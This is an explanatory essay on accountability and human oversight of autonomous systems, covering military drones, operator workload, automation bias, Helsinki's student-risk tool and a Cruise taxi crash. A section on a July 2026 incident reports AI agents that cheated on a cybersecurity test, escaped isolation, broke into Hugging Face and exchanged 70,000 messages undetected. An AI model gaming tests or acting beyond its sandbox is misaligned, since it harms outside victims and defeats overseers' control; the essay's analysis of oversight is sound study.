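Suppose the drone in the table had its camera turned sideways and filmed families in their courtyards. It stayed 1,080 metres from the square, but the village extends 400 metres on that side, so the nearest houses were 680 metres away. Apart from the deviation that needs explaining, the drone met every requirement in the table, but it still violated the villagers' privacy.

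The mistake was judging that staying outside the circle counts as respecting privacy. That was reasonable if the camera pointed straight down, but nobody wrote down this assumption or made it a requirement. Verdiesen and colleagues describe how a formal system can start from observations marked true or false, compute which norms the flight met, and work up the hierarchy to the values. Such a system would report that the army had respected the villagers' privacy. It cannot detect a faulty "counts as" judgement, because it uses that judgement as a rule in its calculation.

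A flight can also violate a norm without harming the value behind it. A drone with a broken camera that drifts 60 metres into the zone violates the norm but films no one. Verdiesen and colleagues write that checking norms also shows whether people are fulfilling the values. This is true only if the judgements connecting norms to values are correct, so a debrief report should state which norms the flight met and treat the value as a separate question.

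In this case, the army could require the camera to point downwards near the village, record its direction and make operators delete any footage of courtyards. Verdiesen and colleagues name privacy near a village as a value to add in future work, along with human rights and "fuzzier norms". These values will be harder to check than a boundary, because people must make more judgements to translate them into something a drone can record.

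### Returning the findings to the next flight

The original method has two stages, with feedback between them. Verdiesen and her co-authors add a review stage, in which a forum holds people accountable for what the observations revealed. Verdiesen applies this to the surveillance drone and lists the drone as the actor and the mission debrief as the forum. Neither fits Bovens's definition comfortably, because a drone cannot explain its conduct and a debrief attended only by the people who ran the mission would have them judging themselves. A designer should instead name the planner, the operator or the commander as the actor, and choose a forum that includes someone from outside the mission.

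To bring the findings back to the interpretation stage, Verdiesen uses the Five-Point Systems Framework, the World Bank checklist. It describes feedback as a loop in which people share information, give feedback, and then act on it and report back. For her example of the weapon that averaged its confidence scores, she fills in the five parts as follows:

| Part | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Correct the requirement before the weapon's next use |
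| People | The body conducting the after-action review and an outside auditing committee give feedback, and a weapon review committee monitors and acts on it |
| Process | After-action review, audit, technical modification, then a weapon review before redeployment |
| Tools | Advanced information technology for investigating, auditing and modifying the weapon |
| Environment | The Ministry of Defence, the auditing committee and the companies that supply the weapon and its software |

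Who is involved, and when, depends on the type of accountability. For example, a court acts after a violation of the law, while politicians may hold a hearing after an incident or as part of a post-mission review. Professional review starts when someone breaks an internal rule, for instance when the after-action review finds a deviation from the criteria set before use.

This last trigger would not have worked in Verdiesen's own example, because the weapon had met its criterion. Reviewers found the fault only by looking at data that the requirement did not cover. A review stage that examines only failed flights will miss faults in the requirements. Reviewers should also examine a sample of flights that passed, using data beyond what the checks required.

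Verdiesen also limits feedback to information about compliance with the criteria. She sets aside the types that the World Bank work distinguishes (complaints, suggestions, monitoring and satisfaction) because they come from users or customers. She excludes social accountability, in which organisations answer to interest groups and the public, because it has no formal process and no possibility of sanctions. Yet the villagers are most likely to notice the sideways camera, and information about compliance would never reveal it. She does want non-governmental organisations and vulnerable groups on the committees, although her example includes none. An army could go further and let villagers' complaints start a review, even if the villagers cannot impose sanctions.

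The reviewers also have to decide which level of the hierarchy to correct. Correcting the requirement is enough to fix the averaged scores, but the camera needs a new norm, since no requirement about position will solve the problem. If the villagers say they are afraid of the drone whether or not it films them, the army has left out a value and has to start again from the top of the hierarchy.

### Whether the method closes the gaps during use

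Verdiesen proposes the Glass Box method as a way to reduce the gaps in blocks 2 and 5, where an autonomous weapon has neither independent oversight nor ongoing human control. In her grid, interpretation fills the column before use, observation the column during use, and review the column after use. The drone case shows when these activities would actually take place on a single flight:

| Block during use | Entry for the drone | When it happens |
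|---|---|---|
| 2. Governance | Monitoring, with the coordinates of the zones and the area of operation as inputs | People enter the coordinates before take-off |
| 5. Socio-technical | The drone as a black box | No person does anything |
| 8. Technical | Verification of the flight path | Evaluators check the path after landing |

The human part of the process takes place only before and after the drone's flight. Verdiesen and colleagues assume there is no contact with the drone in flight, for example because communications have failed or the operator is unprepared, and acknowledge that nobody can then see a violation or intervene. Calling block 5 a black box describes these two gaps but does not fill them for a single flight. The entries therefore belong in the columns for before and after use.

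The claim is more plausible for a whole mission. If a drone makes 20 flights, evaluators can find a violation on the first and correct the plan for the second, so observation happens during the mission. This works only if they finish before the next flight, which they can't do if an evaluation takes three hours and flights leave two hours after the previous landing. Verdiesen and colleagues recognise that thorough checks can delay operations, and suggest checking at random intervals or changing the requirement when it is not crucial. Block 2 would also need someone independent to read the results between flights. With weapons, checking between flights is little help, because the first flight may already have destroyed a civilian lorry.

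The method is more helpful after use, when it narrows the technical accountability gap but does not close it. Suppose the army had required the weapon in the lorry case to attack only certain types of military vehicle. A photograph of the wreck would prove that the weapon had broken this rule, even if the operator could not explain the attack. A forum would have that evidence but would still not know why the weapon chose the lorry, because the method deliberately excludes the machine's internal reasoning. Verdiesen leaves that question to research on explainable AI, which tries to make the reasons for a system's decisions understandable to people.

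If communication during the flight is possible, Verdiesen and colleagues would extend the norms to the drone's behaviour in the air. An operator would then receive an alert that the drone is approaching the village, and could turn it around if she noticed the alert and had enough time to act.

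## Supervising the system while it runs

Alerting an operator is only one way to supervise a machine while it runs. At the end of their paper on the nine-block model, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum suggested three ways an army could strengthen the column for use. It could add a monitoring process in block 2, a mechanism for operators in block 5, or a mechanism in block 8 that controls the machine's goals. They left all three to later research and expected that the blocks before and after use would probably have to change as well.

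| Remedy | Mechanism | Preconditions | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2: independent monitoring | Someone outside the operating organisation watches the system in use | Access, expertise, and a route to a person who can stop the system | Skilled staff, and some loss of secrecy | The monitor sees a problem but cannot stop it |
| Block 5: a mechanism for operators | A person watches, and can veto, interrupt or take over | A working link, enough time, understanding and authority | Crews that grow with the number of machines | Missed alerts, misplaced trust, late handover |
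| Block 8: built-in limits | The machine keeps within a preset area, period or type of target | Limits that its sensors can measure, and surroundings its designers foresaw | Lost flexibility, including refusals of legitimate actions | Unforeseen situations, faulty sensors, tampering |

### Why approving every action defeats the purpose

The obvious mechanism for block 5, requiring the operator to approve each action, removes the machine's executive autonomy, which is its freedom to choose its own means. The army then has a remotely operated weapon with a good autopilot. This may be the right choice, but it gives up the advantages of autonomy, such as speed or the ability to work without a radio link.

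Autonomy and human oversight conflict over only some decisions. A drone, for example, can choose its own route and height while a person approves each target. The designer can list the decisions the machine makes and require human approval only for the few that are irreversible, provided a person has time to consider them.

Manheim and Homewood set two conditions for supervising a machine in real time. The supervisor must understand the system and its outputs, and must be able to intervene before the harm occurs. The second condition is a comparison of times:

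time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to take effect < time until harm

Some systems run too fast for a person to keep up. Others are slow enough but fail the first condition. When a language model changes the code of a complex program, engineers can test the result, but even its own developers often cannot predict what a change will do, so watching the edits as they appear achieves little. If either condition fails, a person who clicks "approve" adds only what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer" of human oversight to an automated process.

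Giving operators a veto leaves the machine more freedom than requiring their approval. The machine announces what it is about to do and does it unless someone objects. Silence counts as consent, even if the operator was looking at another screen and missed the announcement. Where even a veto is too slow, people can only set limits in advance, interrupt the machine, or take over when it reaches the edge of its competence.

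### How well overseers detect errors

An operator with enough time may still miss an error, or notice it and not correct it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reviewed the evidence in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper covers automated decisions about people, such as those on benefit claims, and concentrates on the period when a person can still change the outcome.

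The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published the most recent study in the review in 2025. It ran field experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, along with interviews and workshops. Some professionals received recommendations from an AI system, and others decided without them. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. They found no tendency among the professionals to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones. The professionals also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

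EDPS gives no effect sizes, and fairness in hiring is harder to judge than whether a drone has crossed a line. But the result matters for block 5 because some of these people may have noticed the bias and gone along with it, which better displays would not fix.

Experiments in medicine have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were also affected. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. Their choices became less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. Explanations meant to help the overseer may therefore make a bad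 recommendation more convincing.

Supervising automation was a problem long before current AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Cummings wrote in 2017 that time pressure can make automation bias worse.

High agreement between people and machines is weaker evidence of automation bias than it is often taken to be. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Suppose such a system were wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000. Officers who rejected exactly those 50 would agree with it 95 per cent of the time. So would officers who rejected 50 cases at random, but they would catch only two or three of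 the errors. Auditors therefore need to know how often overseers reject wrong outputs, which testers sometimes measure by planting errors.

Overseers also need permission to overrule the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

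All of these people judged one case at a time, with the material in front of them. None supervised a moving machine, so applying the results to drones is a pessimistic inference. A drone operator has less time and must also stay alert on quiet days. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

They also list preconditions for monitoring and intervening, which a designer can turn into questions about one alert:

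- Does the drone report its position soon enough?
- Will the operator notice the alert among all the others?
- Will she understand that the drone is heading for a funeral?
- Does she have the skill, the authority and the willingness to turn it around?
- Is turning it around possible at that moment, and at an acceptable cost?

The radiologists had trouble with the third question, and the Polish advisers with the fourth. Training would help the radiologists, but managers would have to change their own behaviour to help the advisers.

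### How many machines one person can watch

A simple calculation can rule out some designs before anyone builds them. The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose each drone raises 6 alerts an hour, and the operator needs 45 seconds to deal with one. With *n* drones, she needs

*n* × 6 × 45 = 270*n* seconds of attention an hour.

Twenty drones need 5,400 seconds of supervision every hour. An hour has only 3,600 seconds, so one person cannot supervise them all, however skilled she is. Eight drones need 2,160 seconds, or 60 per cent of the hour.

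It might seem that she could manage 13 drones, which need 3,510 seconds. But alerts do not arrive in an orderly line. If they come at random moments and each takes the same time *t*, a standard result from the theory of queues gives the average wait before she turns to a new alert, where *ρ* is the share of her time that alerts take up:

average wait = *ρt* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

| Drones per operator | Attention needed per hour | Share of the hour | Average wait |
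|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,160 s | 60% | 34 s |
| 10 | 2,700 s | 75% | 68 s |
| 13 | 3,510 s | 97.5% | about 15 minutes |
| 20 | 5,400 s | 150% | grows without limit |

Even with eight drones to supervise, an operator resolves an alert on average 79 seconds after it arrives. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers almost 1.6 kilometres in that time. If it raises the alert a kilometre before the boundary of a closed area, it will usually be inside before she has finished. The drone has to raise the alert earlier, or wait outside the boundary without being told to until she answers.

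The army can hire more people. Three operators could share 20 drones, which would take nine people working eight-hour shifts around the clock, not counting cover for leave. The army could also raise the alert threshold, though operators would then miss more real problems, or cut the time spent on each alert. To bring the workload for 20 drones down to 2,160 seconds, the operator would have to deal with each alert in 18 seconds, and people defer to the machine under that kind of pressure.

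The calculation can rule out an impossible workload, but a workload that passes may still be unsafe because the calculation leaves out breaks, other duties and fatigue. The acceptable share of the hour has to come from trials with the actual crew.

### Practical measures for overseers

The EDPS recommends that organisations give reviewers time in proportion to the difficulty of the judgement. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving, for example, takes less time than deciding whether it shows an offence. The EDPS also recommends that training show operators cases in which the system failed and have them practise responding, because research has found that direct exposure to failures reduces automation bias. Training should also teach them which kind of error matters more in their work, since wrongly blocking a bank payment annoys a customer but missing a cancer on a scan can kill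 a patient.

Several measures change the order or the number of judgements:

- The overseer records her own judgement first and only then sees the machine's. EDPS recommends this for tasks that are not time-sensitive, so it suits a review of target criteria better than an alert in flight.
- A second person checks critical decisions, which EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. The second person can review the first decision, or both can decide separately without seeing each other's answer. Separate decisions prevent the first from influencing the second.
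- At intervals, the overseer answers a short question about the state of the system or deals with a simulated anomaly. These awareness checkpoints are meant to keep her attention from drifting, and they also provide a record of how attentive she was.

Requiring two people to judge every alert from the 20 drones would raise the work to 10,800 seconds an hour. If each person can do 2,160 seconds of work in that hour, the job takes five people. An army might require two people only for decisions about force and let one person handle the rest.

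When there are too many decisions to check them all, EDPS accepts sampling, with more frequent checks on cases that are risky or in which the system has low confidence. It warns that reviewers of a sample usually find a harm after it has happened, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. Sampling can therefore improve a surveillance programme over time, but it does not protect against a weapon's first mistake.

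The EDPS wants regular external audits of the overseers' work, covering the interface, the number of alerts, the training, and whether the organisation welcomes challenges. If an operator misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why she had so many alerts before they ask why she failed to stop the machine. An organisation should not use overseers as an excuse to deploy a system that performs badly.

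EDPS cites research to support training with failures, but it supports the checkpoints with an example from airport-style X-ray screening and gives no figures for their effect. Designers should treat the checkpoints as sensible proposals and measure whether they work.

### Limits built into the machine

Engineers and policymakers often propose block 8 as the solution to the gap in block 5. It can reduce how often someone would need to intervene, but it does not put a person in control during the flight.

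Existing limits on operation include the altitudes, speeds and weather in which pilots may use an automatic flight system, the dose ranges of a hospital infusion pump, and the safety cage around an industrial robot. Manheim and Homewood note that people still monitor all three continuously, and that accidents still happen through error, miscommunication or alert fatigue. Without a person monitoring, the limits work only if engineers foresaw every relevant scenario and the machine gets sufficient feedback about its own state. A limit can also fail if its mechanism breaks or an adversary gets around it.

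These conditions are much easier to meet for some limits than for others. A time limit needs only a clock, and a limit on the number of attacks needs only a counter. A limit on area needs a reliable position, which an enemy can falsify by interfering with satellite navigation. A limit on the type of target depends on the machine's ability to recognise the target, which failed in the lorry case. An army worried about misclassification should therefore rely first on limits on time and area.

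A time limit reduces the chance that the weapon will mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Suppose, for illustration, that two civilian lorries an hour pass through the weapon's area and that it mistakes one in 100 for a military vehicle. Over a nine-hour flight it encounters 18 lorries, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17 per cent. Limiting the flight to one hour reduces that chance to about 2 per cent. A cap of one attack would not change these chances, but it would prevent a second strike.

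The calculation assumes that each mistake is independent. In practice, a weapon that misidentifies one lorry may misidentify every lorry of the same model, so a single fault can cause several wrong strikes in a row. This makes the cap on attacks more useful than the probabilities suggest. However, a weapon limited to a short flight and one attack will often return without having found a legitimate target.

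### Interruption and handover

A command to abort fills part of block 5 without requiring anyone to approve each action. It is available only for partially autonomous weapons and depends on a radio link, so the designers must decide what the weapon does when the link fails. If it aborts, an enemy can stop it by jamming the signal, but if it carries on, jamming removes the last human check. Aborting is the better default wherever civilians may be present, because the army can repeat a failed mission.

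In a handover, the machine signals a person to take over. Gaube and colleagues treat this as the least demanding of three forms of effective oversight. In error detection, the overseer has to find faults that the machine has not reported. In what they call synergy, the overseer relies on the machine when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong, so that the two do better together than either would alone. Even in a handover, the overseer has to know what is going on when the signal arrives.

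One common false assumption about oversight, according to the EDPS, is that machines will hand over control in unusual situations. A system may register high uncertainty and carry on because it has no mechanism for passing the decision to a person. Designers have to build that mechanism and check that someone is available to respond. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving vehicle that pulls over and awaits instructions, which works only if somebody notices.

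While the surveillance drone waits for an answer to its request, it needs a safe state, such as circling outside the closed area, and a rule for when nobody answers. With eight drones per person, the wait averages about half a minute, but with 13 it could outlast the fuel, in which case the drone should fly home.

### The July 2026 incident as a failure of supervision

Block 2 lacks an independent observer, and neither operators nor built-in limits supply one. An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen without one. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

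OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and *Fortune*'s coverage place the attack between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them.

The test environment, block 8 in the grid, did not confine the agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent five seconds on each would need 97 hours, so nobody could have supervised the agents by reading along. Block 5 also failed, because whatever monitoring OpenAI had did not lead anyone to stop the attack in time. Block 2 was empty, and the victim gave the first public warning.

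California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that he described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This is a plaintiff's allegation, but a court, which is a forum in Bovens's sense, could test it.

METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and published its findings on 26 August. On 28 July, it had published an outline of the questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents and the access they might need. According to Tom's Guide, METR examines transcripts, interviews employees and studies the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. The public learned something about the incident within about six weeks, far sooner than after Hawija. But the investigation began after the attack had ended, so it belongs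 in block 3.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The companies' next step comes closer to block 2. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pledged to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Independent evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. An army has the same difficulty with its targeting data.

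The arrangements that followed differ considerably. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report of 15 October carried by CNA, describes Anthropic's terms. OpenAI announced its own programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), carried by Boise State Public Radio, compares the programme with Altman's promise.

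| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees, with SecureBio and Accenture's AI business in more limited roles | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever each project needs, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems |
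| Talking to staff | METR asked for private interviews | Mainly pre-approved employees, though assessors can ask to speak to others |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |

Only METR has this access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest of the company's three tiers, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the METR team. This is true of the team's conclusions, but the redactions could still remove the evidence for them.

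The projects at OpenAI are temporary and have a fixed scope. Apollo Research wrote in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them, including when OpenAI uses the models internally. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

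Critics say this falls short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. On the reported terms he is right, since ordinary employees are not limited to a list of approved colleagues. The agreement does let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what it could not check.

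The other weak point is independence, because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against other significant commercial ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. METR is better placed, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The EDPS cites the Oxford researcher Johann Laux, who recommends fixed terms or rotation for overseers so that they do not come to share the interests of the organisation they watch.

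### Whether the evaluators can stop anything

CNA and NPR describe rights to see, ask and publish, but neither mentions a right to halt a training run, withdraw a model or disconnect an agent. A METR employee who noticed another attack in progress would have to persuade someone at the company to stop it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the evaluators provide oversight without control.

They may still have some influence. Engineers who know that an outsider can read the monitoring records have a reason to act on them, and a company that ignored a warning would risk that becoming public later. This pressure works over weeks, while the July attack lasted three days. It also depends on voluntary arrangements that the companies could let lapse. When a four-month pilot ends without a successor, nothing fills that part of block 2.

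A stronger design would let the evaluator trigger a suspension without letting her run the system. The contract could list a few conditions, such as an agent found outside its test environment, and require the company to suspend the activity within an hour of her notice. A named executive could overrule her, but only in writing, and she would be free to publish that she had been overruled. False alarms would interrupt the company's work, which is a reason to keep the list short.

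An army could use the same arrangement with an outside inspector in the operations room. The inspector's notice would recall a drone from a surveillance flight, but if a weapon can't be recalled, the notice would have to come before launch or apply to the next launch.

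## Using the model in schools, on roads and in hospitals

An outside inspector fits easily into a military operations room because an army already has orders, ranks and reports. The nine-block model relies on four such features, most of which civilian systems lack: a mandate stating the operation's purpose, a mission with a beginning and an end, a chain of command, and a final report.

A school that uses software to find struggling students usually decides what the software is for, and it keeps needing the software because new students arrive every year. Teachers choose how to help a student without waiting for orders. Driverless taxis are closer to the military case because a state permit works much like a mandate. The permit is more specific than most mandates because it concerns the vehicles themselves. But a taxi company can give orders only to its own staff, not to passengers, other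 drivers or pedestrians. A hospital has a hierarchy, but the company that supplies its software is outside it. All of these services are ongoing, so nobody writes a final report.

### Helsinki's tool for students at risk

In 2021, the Education Division of the City of Helsinki was developing AI-HOKS, a tool for finding vocational students at risk of dropping out so that staff could support them. HOKS is the Finnish abbreviation for a vocational student's personal study plan. That summer, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran a month-long research clinic on the tool with the city and Saidot, a company that works on AI transparency. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Open Access Resources for AI in Schools* (2021), about a dozen early-career scholars took part, in two groups.

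The first group, de Castro e Silva, Ly and colleagues (2021), in *Municipal Stakeholder Engagement Strategies for Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, borrowed the three layers of the nine-block model. They used them to interpret Article 14(4) of the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed a few months earlier. The center also published this part separately, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*. The draft article listed five things that people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do:

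- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or override its output
- (e) intervene, or stop the system

In the technical layer of measure (b), engineers should understand that the tool's purpose is to find students who need help, not to assess them. The interface should label AI suggestions and explain in simple language which factors led to them. In the socio-technical layer, teachers should feel free to question the tool, for instance by offering support to a student it has not flagged. Teachers and managers should also agree who is responsible for decisions made with its help. In the governance layer, the scholars suggest requiring the Education Division to explain how it considered other information or outcomes before reaching a decision.

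These are sensible measures, but the example of the unflagged student covers only errors that a teacher already suspects. If the tool doesn't flag a quiet student and the teacher doesn't notice her, nothing in the three layers brings her to anyone's attention. The simple explanations may also mislead teachers, as similar ones misled the clinicians choosing antidepressants.

For measure (e), engineers should build the AI part as a separate module so that, if it malfunctions, they can switch off the recommendations and pass the fault to a testing team while students continue to see their grades and courses. Teachers should learn where else to find the data. Users who believe the tool is causing widespread harm should have a way to alert engineers and "governance stakeholders". At the governance layer, the overseer should have the capacity, autonomy and power to stop the system.

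The principle in that last entry doesn't specify who gives this power to whom. A teacher can raise the alarm, but it is unclear who must respond, and harm to one student might not count as widespread. Switching off the tool also leaves its earlier suggestions in place, so someone would still have to check for students it wrongly flagged or missed.

The governance entries for the other measures have the same weakness. The entry for (a) proposes counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result, but somebody has to be responsible for applying this technique. The entry for (c) cites the right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law. The entry for (d) quotes that law's duty on the "data controller" to let people contest a decision, without naming the office that would hear them. Only the entry for (b) names a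 city body that should act.

The phases have also disappeared. The scholars arranged their entries by layer only, perhaps because Article 14 itself concerns oversight while a system is in use. Sorting the entries for measures (b) and (e) by phase shows what is missing:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. The overseer should have the power to stop the tool, but nobody is named to grant it | 2. Alerts go to unnamed "governance stakeholders" | 3. The Education Division might have to explain a decision, but to no named forum |
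| Socio-technical | 4. Training, and an agreement on who answers for decisions | 5. Teachers question suggestions and raise the alarm | 6. Empty |
| Technical | 7. A separate AI module | 8. Labels and explanations, and a way to switch off recommendations | 9. A testing team looks for the fault |

Block 6 is empty because nobody has to account for how they used the recommendations. A school could therefore stop the tool after a fault without learning whether teachers had relied on it too much.

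The layers have also changed meaning. In the nine-block model, the technical layer is the machine, but here it consists mostly of things engineers should do. Elsewhere in the same paper, de Castro e Silva and colleagues put designers and engineers in the middle layer and leave system administrators in the technical one. For each technical measure, a designer who adapts the model should write one entry for what the machine must do and another for who must make sure that it does.

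### The bodies that were missing

That other part of the paper describes most of the bodies that the interpretation of Article 14 lacks. A steering committee sets priorities for oversight. A Build Team of city staff develops the tool with teachers, parents and students. An Assurance Team monitors and assesses the tool, and is responsible for starting the process of taking it out of service. Ad hoc working groups handle urgent matters.

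If the scholars had put these bodies into the grid, then in block 1 the steering committee could have granted the power to stop the tool, and in block 5 the alarm could have gone to the Assurance Team. Block 2 would still have lacked an independent observer, since the Assurance Team belongs to the city. The scholars want outsiders on the committee and in the working groups, but they don't say how many or with what powers.

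The paper also divides the technology's life into stages, from exploration through design and development to maintenance and evaluation, but keeps these separate from the five measures. The stages describe how a tool is built, so they do not show when a teacher, an engineer or the city has to act once students are using it.

The clinic's second group dealt with participation. Drobotowicz, Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *The Playbook on participation and accountability in City Challenges*, proposed a four-phase process in which the city would observe a problem, explore it with the people affected, plan actions, and implement them. They stressed the need to include students, especially those from vulnerable groups. By then the city had run a pilot and was in the last phase, so they invited it to return to the first.

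They wanted the city to discuss whether the main problem was students dropping out or outdated teaching, a basic question that a mandate would normally have settled before anyone built the tool. The answer affects every block below, because a tool that helps counsellors find students at risk needs different data, users and tests from one that changes how teachers teach.

### The adopted law and the fate of the tool

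The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689, with several changes to Article 14. The draft called for overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, and the final text changed this to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The final text also requires the stop procedure to halt the system in a safe state. The clinic had already described such a state for AI-HOKS, in which students can use the service without the AI recommendations.

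A change outside Article 14 matters more for the governance layer. Article 26 obliges the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The city is therefore now responsible for meeting the principle that the overseer should have enough power to stop the tool. Other articles provide some of the missing phases, which a designer who works from Article 14 alone will overlook. Article 72 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market, to monitor how it performs afterwards. Under Article 85, anyone who believes that a rule has been broken can complain to a supervisory authority, and Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation.

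None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including several in education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

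It is unclear whether that list covers a tool like AI-HOKS. De Castro e Silva and colleagues expected the Act to classify it as high-risk. The final list covers software that decides on admission, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education a person should receive, or monitors tests for cheating, but it does not mention predicting drop-out. AI-HOKS would therefore be covered only if its predictions count as evaluating learning outcomes, which is plausible if they rely on grades and steer a student's studies.

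The fate of AI-HOKS is unclear. Grek and Tapio (2023), two staff members at Helsinki's vocational college, described a national project that ran from 2022 to 2023 with €1.4 million from the education ministry in *Ammatillisen koulutuksen oppimisanalytiikan kehittäminen* ("Developing learning analytics in vocational education"). They placed responsibility for the ethical use of such software primarily on management, but did not mention AI-HOKS. In December 2023, the city adopted eight principles for data and AI, including human oversight, according to *Helsinki commits to explainable AI and human oversight* (Wray, 2023). Helsinki also has a public register of AI systems in use.

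The clinic's work is therefore a proposal, and there is no evidence that its layers made the tool safer. Similar tools have been tested or put into use elsewhere. In autumn 2024, students at a vocational college in neighbouring Vantaa tested software that identifies who needs support, according to Business Vantaa's *Annie Advisor's AI pilot testing in Vantaa was a success*. In Malaysia, a system that identifies students at risk of dropping out operates in more than 10,000 schools. UNICEF's *Future ready and resilient* credits this to a six-month pilot in which 670 principals, teachers, counsellors and officials were consulted and trained. Both accounts come from organisations that promote the projects, so they are better evidence of who took part than of how well the oversight works.

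### Driverless taxis in California

Verdiesen and her co-authors suggested automated vehicles as a next test of their framework. California is a useful place to try it because several public bodies supervise driverless taxis there, and a 2023 crash tested the connections between them.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it pulled over to the side of the road. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month, explaining that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so moved the taxi out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

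The grid for California at the time of the crash looks like this:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for the vehicles and from its Public Utilities Commission for carrying passengers | 2. No regulator follows the trips, though police see the cars on the street | 3. The DMV can suspend permits, the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) can investigate defects and require recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate crashes |
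| Socio-technical | 4. The company trains its remote staff and decides when and where to send cars, within its permits | 5. Remote assistants advise a car that needs help | 6. The company reports crashes to the DMV and NHTSA |
| Technical | 7. Limits on roads, speeds and weather | 8. The car detects faults and collisions and brings itself to a safe stop | 9. Video and sensor records |

This grid is fuller than the Dutch one, particularly in the governance layer. A permit applies to a specific company and its vehicles, and the issuing body can revoke it. The crash still exposed three weak points.

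The first was in block 8. Pulling over is a reasonable response to most faults, but it was wrong with a person under the car. Which state is safe depends on the situation, so the machine has to recognise the situation before choosing one. The remote assistants in block 5 were no real backup, because the manoeuvre took only seconds and the car did not need their permission.

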